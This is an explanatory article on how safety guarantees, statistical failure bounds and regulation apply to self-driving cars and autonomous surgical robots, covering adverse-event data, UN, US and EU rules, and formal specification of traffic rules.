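# Safety guarantees for self-driving cars and surgical robots: the mathematics and the evidence they need

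## What a safety guarantee says, and why cars and surgical robots need one

A safety guarantee is a claim that the harm a machine does will stay below a stated level, given listed assumptions and a stated confidence. Engineers have long made such claims for aircraft, railway signals and nuclear plants, whose control software follows only rules that people wrote. Self-driving cars and surgical robots are harder cases. They work on or among people, they move with enough force to kill, and their software may include a neural network, a learned component whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules.

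### How the two machines work

A self-driving car repeats the same steps many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings. Perception software turns the recordings into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed, and works out where the car is. Prediction software estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning software then picks a path and a speed, and a controller converts them into steering, throttle and brake commands. The hardware and software that perform this whole task are together called the automated driving system.

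Developers use learned components mainly in perception, because nobody can write down rules for what a pedestrian looks like in camera pixels. Many also train the prediction and planning stages, and some train a single network that takes in camera images and outputs a path. The controller is more often ordinary code built on equations of motion. Errors in one stage carry into the next, so a car can hit a cyclist the perception software missed even if the controller follows its path perfectly.

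Most surgical robots make no decisions. With the da Vinci, the best known, a surgeon sits at a console and the machine copies the surgeon's hand movements with miniature instruments inside the patient. A few robots do more. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes the TSolution One, which prepares bone for hip and knee replacements. Planning software designs the operation around the patient's anatomy, and the robot mills the bone while the surgeon watches. Before the cutting starts, the surgical team has to register the plan, which means matching its coordinates to the patient's bone on the operating table. Registration has the same role as perception in a self-driving car, and an error in it displaces every later cut.

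Learned components are rarer in surgery than on the road. Lee and colleagues reviewed the 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared from 2015 to 2023. The agency recognised machine learning in only two, where it helped with registration, camera control and measurement. Makers of three others advertised machine learning that the FDA's summary documents did not mention. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a talk from the FDA office that covers surgical devices, describes another example, Moon Surgical's Maestro, whose learned software tracks the instruments and moves the camera by itself to keep a chosen one centred in the picture.

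### Levels of autonomy

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, and surgical robotics adopted the idea. In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2017) proposed six levels for medical robots because, they said, medical robots lacked the definitions that cars had. Lee and colleagues use a version that starts at Level 1, and *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* describes its upper levels.

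| Level | Cars (SAE) | Surgical robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does everything; the car may warn, or brake briefly in an emergency | No autonomy (absent from the scale of Lee and colleagues) |
| 1 | The system steers or controls speed | The surgeon controls the robot continuously |
| 2 | The system does both; the driver watches the road throughout | The robot carries out preprogrammed actions for one task |
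| 3 | The system drives under set conditions; the driver takes over on request | The robot generates a plan for the individual patient; the surgeon approves and supervises |
| 4 | The system drives under set conditions and reaches a safe stop without help | The robot performs complete procedures with minimal human intervention |
| 5 | The system drives wherever a person could | The robot operates with no human involvement |

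A taxi with nobody at the wheel is a Level 4 car. Surgical robots are much less autonomous. Lee and colleagues placed 42 of their 49 robots at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. Regulators are still developing rules for the more autonomous ones. The FDA issued draft guidance for surgical robots in September 2026 (Kelly 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*) and announced a workshop for early December (FDA 2026, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities*).

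Levels of surgical autonomy are only a rough guide to danger. *Surgery 4.0* puts robotic bone milling at Level 4 because the robot removes tissue by itself, while Lee and colleagues put the TSolution One at Level 3 because the surgeon still decides whether to execute the plan. Both descriptions are accurate, and Lee and colleagues note that risk depends on the procedure. It is better for a guarantee to describe the autonomous surgical function, the particular action that the robot chooses and carries out, than to quote a level.

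### The four parts of a guarantee

An invented example of a safety guarantee is that, in adult knee replacements with a CT-based plan, the robot cuts more than one millimetre outside the plan in fewer than one operation in 10,000, with 95% confidence. The patients and the task are the operating conditions. The property that must always hold is staying within a millimetre of the plan. One in 10,000 is the tolerable rate of failure. The 95% means that the method used to calculate the bound, if used repeatedly, would produce one that is too low at most one time in twenty. "Our cars are safer than human drivers" leaves out the roads, the kind of harm, the size of the difference and the confidence, so nobody can tell what evidence would refute it.

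Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the failure rate of a classifier, a network that assigns each input to a category, as

G = Σₓ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] · O(x)

Here N(x) is the network's answer for input x, and f(x) is the correct one. The bracket is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. O(x) is the operational profile, the probability of meeting x in use. The sum, G, is the chance of failure on a random demand, which is the reliability measure in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. A statistical guarantee uses test data to compute a number U such that G ≤ U with the stated confidence.

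The failure rate G depends on the operating conditions, which enter through the term O(x). Suppose a pedestrian detector errs on 1% of night images and 0.01% of day images. If a tenth of the driving happens at night, G is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.0001, or about 0.0011. If the operator moves the cars to a night service and half the driving happens in the dark, G rises to about 0.005, more than four times as high, even though the code is the same. A guarantee should therefore state the operating conditions it covers. A classification error also does not always cause an injury, so a guarantee about harm needs a further argument connecting the component's errors to the behavior of the whole machine.

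### Proof, statistics and engineering process

A proof covers every case in a mathematical model. Suppose a car travels at speed v, reacts within time t and can brake at a deceleration of b. If it always keeps a clear distance of at least vt + v²/2b, it will never hit a stationary obstacle. At 20 metres per second, with half a second to react and braking at 8 metres per second squared, that distance is 35 metres. Within the model, the failure rate is zero, and proving this requires no sampling. But on a wet road that halves the braking, the car needs 60 metres. If it keeps only 35, it crashes even though the theorem is still true, because the road no longer fits the model's assumptions. The same happens if the perception software misses the obstacle.

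A statistical guarantee bounds how often a system fails over a population of trips or operations, using a sample of that population. It does not predict the outcome of any single case. Bensalem and colleagues favour this kind of guarantee for learned components. They argue that some conventional software is simple enough for engineers to hope it has no faults, whereas failures in a neural network are too easy to find for anyone to expect perfection. The bound requires data, and it no longer applies if the cases in use stop resembling the sample.

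The third kind of support comes from the engineering process. Standards such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles and DO-178C for aircraft software prescribe how a team should find hazards, write requirements, and review and test code. The team then argues that a product built this way is fit for use. This argument does not establish a failure rate by itself. It also depends on a written specification, which a learned component often lacks. Bensalem and colleagues find that for these components the standards offer high-level principles but do not specify concrete methods. Real claims combine all three kinds of support, with a proof for the controller, statistics for perception, and process evidence for the wiring and ordinary code.

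### Why a missing guarantee matters more here than in a chatbot

Chatbots and recommender systems, which pick the next video or product, have no such guarantees either, and companies release them anyway. Most of their errors do little harm and are reversible. Arriaga, Adam and colleagues (2025) write in *Bayesian Inverse Physics for Neuro-Symbolic Robot Learning* that users may correct a language model's mistake afterwards, while a robot fails in real time, sometimes irreversibly, and an error in a powerful machine can kill at once. The difference is one of degree, since bad medical advice from a chatbot can also kill, though usually only after a person acts on it.

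Autonomy removes that pause. One risk Agler lists is that a device may carry out its own error before the user can interrupt it. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 14 metres in a second, roughly the time an attentive driver needs to react. Agler also lists the loss of awareness that comes from having little to do, and automation bias, the tendency of clinicians to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. Automation bias weakens the main safeguard in the Level 2 and Level 3 robots that Lee and colleagues surveyed, which is a surgeon who reviews what the robot is about to do.

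Patients and pedestrians can do little to protect themselves. An anaesthetised patient cannot flinch or object, and Agler warns that autonomous systems may not adapt to unusual anatomy or an unexpected patient state. Pedestrians never agreed to the risk. In October 2023, in San Francisco, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over, a fallback manoeuvre meant to make the situation safe, and the taxi dragged the pedestrian about six metres.

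Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars because every one of them would have made the same mistake. A software fault is present in every copy from the day of the update, whereas a human driver's or surgeon's bad habit is limited to that person. Failures among a thousand cars running the same program are therefore not independent, and many can happen at once when the weather or street layout triggers a shared fault. Repairs spread just as quickly, which is an advantage over retraining people, but someone has to notice the fault first.

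### Reported harm from surgical robots

The longest record is MAUDE, the FDA's public database of reports about medical devices. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) found 10,624 reports on surgical robots in MAUDE from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries, against more than 1.7 million operations. In 1,078 of the reports, instruments moved uncontrollably, failed to work, or otherwise operated in ways the surgeon did not intend; 52 of these reports involved injuries and two involved deaths. The team reviewed 86 of the deaths by hand, and the people who filed the reports had attributed about half of those to the ordinary risks of surgery. Almost all of the reports concern robots under a surgeon's direct control, so they are evidence about machinery and training more than about autonomy.

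Surgical robots have been used much more since then. Hsieh and Huang (2025), in *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, counted 66,651 reports from January 2015 to June 2025, over an estimated 15.9 million da Vinci operations. There were 55.2 reported injuries and 3.1 reported deaths per 100,000 operations, or about 8,800 reported injuries and 490 reported deaths in all.

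These figures are not failure rates. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* says the reports can't be used to calculate rates, follow them over time or compare devices. Many events go unreported, nobody has verified that the device caused the harm, and the database doesn't record how often hospitals use each device. Researchers can estimate usage from company figures, as both studies did, but the other two problems remain. Alemzadeh and colleagues found malfunctions in 0.46% of operations using MAUDE reports, while hospitals that published their own records averaged 3%. The count is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the harm the robot caused, because under-reporting makes the robot look safer than it is and unverified causes make it look more dangerous.

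Machine logs avoid part of the problem. Pham (2025), in *AUA 2025*, summarises an analysis of the manufacturer's own data on all 1,835,192 operations with the da Vinci X and Xi models in 2022. The system raised at least one alert in 2.45% of them, and teams abandoned 0.07% and converted 0.05% to another technique. That is 70 abandoned operations per 100,000, compared with the 2.1 that Hsieh and Huang found in the reports. The periods and models differ, and the definitions may too, but a thirtyfold gap suggests that voluntary and manufacturer reporting can miss many cases. The logs record trouble with the machine but not what happened to the patient.

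There is less data on robots that cut by themselves. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* found 140 reports on joint-replacement robots from 2012 to 2025, 48 of them in the last year. But it found usable procedure counts for only two financial years, so we can't tell whether the robots became less reliable or just more common.

The same doubt applies to learned components. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Reuters, in Tuoi Tre News, 2026) examines TruDi, a navigation system that shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are. TruDi drew eight reports of malfunction or injury in about three years on the market before its maker added machine learning in 2021. After that, the FDA received at least 100, and two patients who suffered strokes have sued. The present owner denies any causal link, and Reuters could not verify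 the allegations. The increase is a reason to investigate, but it proves nothing about the software without the number of operations before and after the change.

### The mathematicians' complaint and the cost of waiting

Kutyniok (2025), in *How Can Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Be Ensured?*, argues that users of neural networks lack a general bound on the finished network's error, of the kind that is customary elsewhere in computer science and engineering. The network itself is an explicit formula. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and subtracts a bias, and between layers a simple function, typically one that replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on the results. Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the error on example data. Errors can still arise because the chosen architecture cannot represent the right answer closely enough, the training procedure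 settles on poor weights, or the examples do not prepare the network for new cases. Researchers have error bounds in many settings, though often specialised ones, and for some problems no training method on digital hardware can guarantee a given accuracy.

This is a serious objection to a promise that a network will never fail, but a weaker one to a statistical claim, because a tester can freeze the network, run it on new cases from the operating conditions and bound its failure rate without a theory of why the training worked.

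Advocates of early release argue that human drivers and surgeons haven't been proven safe either. Drivers get a licence by passing a short test, and surgeons qualify through examinations and supervised practice. If the machine is better than the person, they argue, more people die every year we wait for a proof. Let D be the yearly road deaths, s the share of them that occurs in driving the machines would take over, and r the fraction by which the machines would cut those deaths. A year's delay then leads to D × s × r additional deaths. If D is 40,000, roughly the American figure, s is 0.1 and r is 0.2, that is 800 deaths.

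The argument is sound, and it shows that we shouldn't require perfection before release. But it depends on the sign of r. If the machines are 20% worse than human drivers, the same release causes 800 additional deaths a year, and only the kind of evidence used in a guarantee can show whether they are better or worse. A new software version also has no driving record to compare with the trillions of miles that humans have driven.

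In surgery, the comparison depends on where the patient is. Where a competent surgeon is available, waiting to deploy a robot means missing only whatever improvement it would offer over the surgeon. One possible benefit of autonomy that Agler lists is extending specialist care to remote and military settings where no expert is available. There, the alternative may be no operation at all, so a robot somewhat worse than a good surgeon could still save lives.

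## What regulators ask for today

Before a self-driving car or surgical robot is released, somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough to show whether it performs better than a person. In Europe, a government authority decides this for cars, and a licensed private body decides it for surgical robots. In the United States, the FDA decides for surgical robots, while carmakers decide for their own cars. Hardly any of the rules they apply set a maximum failure rate.

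Car regulation follows two models. Under type approval, which Europe and Japan use, an authority examines a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. Under self-certification, which the United States and Canada use, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the safety standards. The regulator checks afterwards by buying and testing cars and by investigating defects.

### The UN rules for automated driving

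On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle standards adopted two texts on automated driving systems, each under a different treaty. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains the difference. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty on type approval, whose members include the EU countries, Japan and South Korea. It is binding, and an approval from one member is valid in the others. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 treaty whose members also include the United States, Canada and China. These three countries are not in the 1958 treaty, and Regulation No. 26 has no legal force in any of them until that country writes it into national law.

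Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) issued a treaty notice on 30 July that gives member states six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that opt out. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier effective date, about a month after adoption.

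Both texts cover SAE Levels 3 to 5. A manufacturer has to show that its system is free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Sandhu and colleagues list what it must produce:

- A safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling hazards from design to retirement. Auditors examine it.
- A safety case for the driving system, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in its stated operating conditions.
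- Test results from simulation, closed tracks and public roads.
- After release, prompt reports of critical events and a yearly account of safety performance.

The rules also assume that the software does not keep learning in the car in a way that changes how it drives. This matters for statistical claims because a bound computed for a fixed network does not carry over once further learning changes its weights.

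The requirements for driving behaviour are qualitative. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's reading of the January 2026 draft, quotes several, including that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that it shall aim to reduce the severity of a collision it can't avoid. Sidley found no quantitative performance requirement, which is what the drafters intended. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum in March that the texts depend more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

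The requirement closest to being measurable is coverage, the degree to which the tests represent the situations the car will meet. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs of Regulation 185. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has a commercial interest in the rule. The manufacturer chooses its own coverage target and must set out the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it used to decide that coverage was reasonable. Assessors judge the combined coverage of all three kinds of testing.

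Coverage also does not measure how often a system fails. Suppose a manufacturer distinguishes four kinds of weather, three light levels, ten road layouts and twenty manoeuvres by other road users. That makes 2,400 combinations, and testing 2,280 of them gives 95% coverage. But a system that fails one time in ten at roundabouts in heavy rain has a 90% chance of passing a single test there. To bound the failure rate, the manufacturer has to repeat the tests and know how often each combination occurs on the road.

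The official guidance on the rules so far requires little statistical justification. Drafts from April and May 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), encourage manufacturers to justify statistically how many people take part in user trials. However, the European Commission's revision removed the references to statistical methods for choosing how many times to test the fallback response, and would have manufacturers describe their reasoning instead. The human benchmark is also unsettled. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would have each manufacturer explain how it determines the safety level of a competent and careful driver, and would accept more than one approach, so two companies could satisfy the same clause with different benchmarks.

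The approval authority reviews the safety case, judges whether the simulation is credible, and may run its own confirmatory tests. How strict the review is will probably vary from country to country. Because approvals are valid across the treaty's members, a manufacturer has some incentive to apply where the review is lightest.

Governments are already working on amendments. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists papers for an October 2026 meeting in Sydney, including a European Commission proposal to harmonise the audits. A British paper identified requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them. Japan asked how the rules should treat end-to-end systems, in which a single network does everything from perception to decision, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause. The mandate for this second phase, also on GlobalAutoRegs, sets January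 2029 as the deadline for the final drafts.

### Cars in the United States

No federal standard covers how well an automated system drives. The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards cover brakes, lights, crash protection and similar equipment, and a car that meets them may be sold with any driving software its maker considers safe. States decide who may operate automated cars on their roads. California requires permits for driverless cars that carry the public. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco had needed no federal approval of its software. It was operating under California permits, which the state suspended three weeks after the incident.

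Before releasing a vehicle that doesn't meet one of the federal equipment standards, for instance because it has no steering wheel, a manufacturer needs an exemption from the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), published on 31 July, describes the procedure. The applicant has to meet one of four grounds in the statute. One is that the standard would stop it selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as vehicles that comply. NHTSA invites public comment and must find that the exemption serves the public interest. It can now permit a small, restricted service first and widen the permission as the system improves. The statute caps most such exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer.

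As a result, a robotaxi without pedals gets a federal safety review but an otherwise identical one with pedals does not, even though both run the same software, which could kill someone.

The July notice also lists NHTSA's plans. The agency has begun several rulemakings to adapt the equipment standards, including a proposal to drop the gear-position display from vehicles without manual controls, since there is no driver to read it. These changes remove obstacles but do not add a driving test. The agency says it has started work on performance requirements for automated driving, which could eventually include a driving test. It is also revising its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and management systems, and is taking comments until July 2027.

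Congress may act first. According to Sidley, the SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework. A House subcommittee forwarded the bill that month by only 12 votes to 11, so it may not pass easily. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says treaty members are expected to start a process for adopting all or part of the UN text, and that a country that finds it cannot do so gives written notice. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly will not copy the text into federal rules.

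### The EU, Britain and China

The European Union has had its own type-approval regulation for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Manufacturers must meet performance requirements, pass tests, and show in documents that the system poses no unreasonable safety risk in the relevant scenarios over its lifetime. The regulation also gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. National approval authorities check compliance with help from technical services, which are test organisations they appoint. Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to bring Regulation 185 into this framework soon.

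Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle will need authorisation as self-driving, and the test is whether it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, so the meaning of "careful and competent" is still under discussion.

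China approves vehicles before sale. In December 2025 its industry ministry conditionally approved two Level 3 cars, each restricted to particular roads and a maximum speed. China is also preparing a national rule for automated driving. Its representative told the UN drafting group in January that the rule follows the UN text but adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). China may therefore have more fixed requirements than countries that adopt the UN text unchanged.

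### Surgical robots in the United States

The FDA reviews most surgical robots before sale. It sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and most surgical robots on the market are in Class II, the middle one. Devices can reach the market by three main routes.

Most surgical robots have taken the FDA's 510(k) route. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must show with data that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. FDA staff review bench tests and software documents, and sometimes animal or patient data.

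A manufacturer can make a De Novo request for a device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. If the FDA grants it, the agency writes "special controls", such as particular tests, for later devices of that kind. The Versius, a surgeon-controlled robot from the British company CMR Surgical, came to the American market this way in 2024. Class III devices, the riskiest, need premarket approval. For this, the manufacturer must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually with evidence from clinical trials.

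The 510(k) test compares a robot with an older device. It doesn't require comparison with a tolerable rate of harm or with the results of a good surgeon. Small increases in harm can also accumulate. If each generation has 5% more complications than the last, and the studies are too small to detect the increase, the tenth generation after the original has about 1.6 times the original complication rate (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.6).

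The role of autonomy in this process is unclear. A robot that decides where to cut seems to raise different questions from one that copies a surgeon's hand, so surgeon-controlled robots should not qualify as its predicates. The TSolution One, which mills bone by itself, still obtained 510(k) clearance because an older bone-milling robot, ROBODOC, could serve as its predicate. A robot that chooses and places its own stitches in soft tissue has no comparable predecessor. Its maker would probably need the De Novo route or premarket approval, and before that the FDA's permission to test the robot on patients.

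The agency's newest documents don't fill this gap. The September draft guidance excludes autonomous systems, which the FDA assigned to the workshop of 2 and 3 December. In August the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, but such papers are for collecting opinions and create no obligations. For now, a company developing an autonomous surgical function has to work out with FDA reviewers, case by case, what evidence it needs. This can produce a sensible trial for one product, but outsiders can't tell in advance what evidence would be enough.

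### European device law and the AI Act

In the EU, a manufacturer submits its surgical robot to a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires the manufacturer to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and to support its claims with a clinical evaluation. The depth of review depends on the device's risk class. The highest class includes devices whose built-in diagnostic function largely determines the treatment, such as closed-loop systems, and arguably includes a robot that analyses the anatomy and acts on the result. The regulation sets no maximum failure rate. The manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, normally following the standard ISO 14971, and the notified body reviews them.

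The AI Act usually classes a medical device as high-risk if it contains AI and needs assessment by a notified body. The manufacturer must then also manage the quality of its training data and make human oversight possible. The device must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the manufacturer declares in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no minimum. The Act as passed in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028. These duties largely do not apply to cars, because EU legislators left cars to the type-approval rules.

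### How civil aviation sets its numbers

Aviation regulators set maximum failure rates in advance. American and European rules for large aeroplanes require a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which the accompanying guidance defines as about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for a "hazardous" failure, the next most severe category, and 10⁻⁵ for a "major" one. The designer classifies each possible failure by its worst consequence and must show that the design meets the matching limit. In addition, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure.

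The figure of one in a billion comes from a short calculation. Past experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth of them due to failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 potential catastrophic failures. Each could then use up a hundredth of the allowance:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

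Nobody could write the equivalent line from the UN driving rules, since they contain no total to divide.

Even in aviation, regulators treat software differently. The standard DO-178C assigns software a level from A to E based on the worst result an error could have, and the level determines how much checking the developer must do. Level A has 71 objectives, compared with 26 for Level D. Level A tests must show, among other things, that each condition in every decision in the code can change that decision's outcome by itself. This evidence about the development process doesn't provide a failure rate, so engineers calculate the one-in-a-billion figure only for hardware faults.

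That process works poorly for learned components. The code that runs a neural network is a few loops of multiplication and addition, and a single input may exercise nearly all of it. Full test coverage of the code therefore provides almost no evidence about the weights, which determine what the network does.

A numerical limit also protects people only if the analysis behind it is right. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as only "major", assuming that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. Two crews could not, and 346 people died in 2018 and 2019. The regulator had set the limits in advance, but Boeing's assumption about pilots' reactions put the failure in the wrong category. Anyone who relies on a surgeon or driver to take over from a machine makes the same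 kind of assumption.

### The dispute over self-certification

Supporters of flexible rules argue that nobody yet knows how to write a good fixed test. Developers would tune their systems to any published list of scenarios, and a rule that specified a particular sensor could hold back a better one. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers selling in the United States, quotes NHTSA's admission that the data and methods for performance standards "do not yet exist". It also objects to the absolute ban on causing collisions, because sensors get blocked and vehicles need distance to brake, so no system could be certain of complying.

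The Alliance accepts safety cases but opposes an official review of them before vehicles are sold. It argues that no country has the technical capacity for reviews as deep as those in the UN text, that the text sets no deadline or appeal procedure, and that delay would hold back vehicles that improve safety. The last point, like any argument that waiting does harm, holds only if the vehicles are safer.

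The non-profit product-testing organisation Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent assessment. It would accept a review by either NHTSA or outside experts.

Both object that no one can measure a "competent and careful human driver" without objective criteria, but they disagree about who should judge safety until such criteria exist.

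Consumer Reports has the stronger argument, because self-certification depends on tests that others can repeat. Under the federal brake standard, a car has to stop within 70 metres from 100 kilometres an hour. A manufacturer may certify this itself because NHTSA can buy the car and measure its stopping distance on a track. A safety case can't be checked this way, because it is an argument that runs to thousands of pages, much of it based on simulations and records that only the manufacturer holds. If the manufacturer is also the only judge of whether the argument succeeds, outsiders can't tell a weak case from a strong one until people are hurt.

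The Alliance's point about capacity is still serious. A reviewer who can't follow the simulation will approve whatever is submitted, and the 737 MAX passed a review by one of the world's most experienced regulators. The Alliance also argues that a judgement about process is no less subjective when an outsider makes it. These are good reasons to train and pay reviewers properly and to publish their criteria, but weaker reasons to have no reviewer, particularly as NHTSA already assesses automated vehicles when their makers ask for exemptions.

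The table sets out who decides under each regime, whether there is a number, and what remains open.

| Regime | Who decides before release | Number for harm | Left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | National approval authority | None | How safe a competent and careful driver is; how much coverage is enough |
| US, cars | The manufacturer; NHTSA only for exemptions; some states by permit | None | What driving performance is acceptable, and who checks the manufacturer's evidence |
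| EU, cars | National approval authority | Indicative: one death per ten million hours | How a manufacturer shows so low a rate before release |
| Britain, cars | Government, from 2027 | None | How to measure "careful and competent" |
| China, cars | Industry ministry | None in the UN text it builds on | Which detailed requirements the national rule will add |
| US, surgical robots | FDA | None in general; special controls may set tests | What evidence an autonomous function needs |
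| EU, surgical robots | Notified body | None; the manufacturer sets its criteria | What accuracy is "appropriate" for a robot that acts by itself |
| Large aeroplanes | Aviation authority | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure | How to assure learned components |

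## Stating the claim and a tolerable rate of harm

Most regulators set no maximum rate of harm, so developers usually have to write the safety claim themselves. They start with the operating conditions, because both the hazards and the tolerable rate depend on them.

### Operating conditions

In the EU, the manufacturer of a driverless car sets the operating conditions, and the car has to recognise them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lists rain and snow, fog, time of day, light, lane markings, type of road and, where relevant, the geographical area. The car must anticipate leaving these conditions. When it reaches their limit, it must stop safely, normally decelerating at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

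A condition that the car can't detect doesn't limit the risk, because the car will keep driving when the condition no longer holds. "At most 5 millimetres of rain an hour, measured by the car's own sensor" is a better condition than "good weather", because the car can act on it and an investigator can check it after a crash.

A surgical claim has to describe the patient as well. In a gallbladder removal, the surgeon usually works through small incisions with a camera (laparoscopy), then clips and cuts the gallbladder's duct and artery. The injury surgeons fear most is damage to the main bile duct, which drains the liver. A review, *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, reports major bile duct injuries in 0.1% of planned operations and 0.3% of emergency ones, so a claim that doesn't specify which it covers leaves the injury rate uncertain by a factor of three. Some conditions are also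 discovered only during the operation. If the robot finds heavy scarring that the claim excludes, it needs a fallback, such as handing over to a surgeon who is already in the room.

Developers can list the conditions without foreseeing everything that can happen within them. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes many automated machines as working in an "open context", where nobody can define the right behaviour for every situation and new situations appear after the design is finished.

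### Hazards with nothing broken

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a short circuit in the brake controller or a software bug. Engineers grade each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and whether the people involved could still avoid the harm. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise while every part works as designed. Rueß and Burton give as examples lens flare distorting a camera image and manhole covers causing false radar reflections.

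The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, divides these hazards by origin in its guidance on the EU regulation. Some come from the specification, because the designers didn't foresee a situation or prescribed the wrong behaviour for it. Others come from the implementation, such as a sensor that detects too little in fog. The Cruise crash in San Francisco involved both, because the car misclassified the collision and performed a pull-over manoeuvre meant for a different kind of crash.

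For medical devices, ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to trace how a hazard leads to harm, both in normal use and after a fault. The probability of harm is the probability that a dangerous situation arises, multiplied by the probability that it then injures someone. If a robot selects the wrong duct to cut in one operation in 1,000, and the supervising surgeon fails to stop one such cut in ten, the probability of harm is one in 10,000 per operation.

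System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is a method for finding hazards in the commands that people and software give. For each command, analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to omit it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. For the command "cut the duct", they quickly find hazards that can occur even when no part is broken, such as cutting the wrong duct, cutting before the clips are on, and stopping halfway through.

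Software can do some of this searching. Sandu, Borgo and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Approach For Modelling And Analysing Surgical Procedures*, modelled one stage of a prostate operation as a sequence of actions and messages. The surgeon asks for clips, the nurse provides them, the assistant applies them, and the surgeon cuts. The team then altered the sequence to represent human mistakes and used a program to find which alterations endanger the patient, for example by leading to a cut without clips. In their model, the surgeon cuts after receiving a message that the clips are on. A robot that works the same way could cut without clips if the message were wrong, so the requirement has to be that the clips are on before the robot cuts.

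### Writing rules that a computer can check

A hazard analysis produces sentences, which are open to interpretation. Temporal logic replaces them with formulas. The tutorial *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) explains that these formulas describe whole sequences of states, so they can express requirements about order and timing.

German traffic law requires drivers to keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead that they can stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, use this formula for the rule:

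G( precedes(x_obs, x) → keeps_safe_distance(x, x_obs) )

Here x is the state of the automated car, meaning its position, speed and so on, and x_obs is the state of the other vehicle. "Precedes" is true when the other vehicle is ahead. The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true", and G means "at every moment". "Keeps_safe_distance" is true when the gap is larger than

d = v²/(2b) − v_obs²/(2b_obs) + v·t

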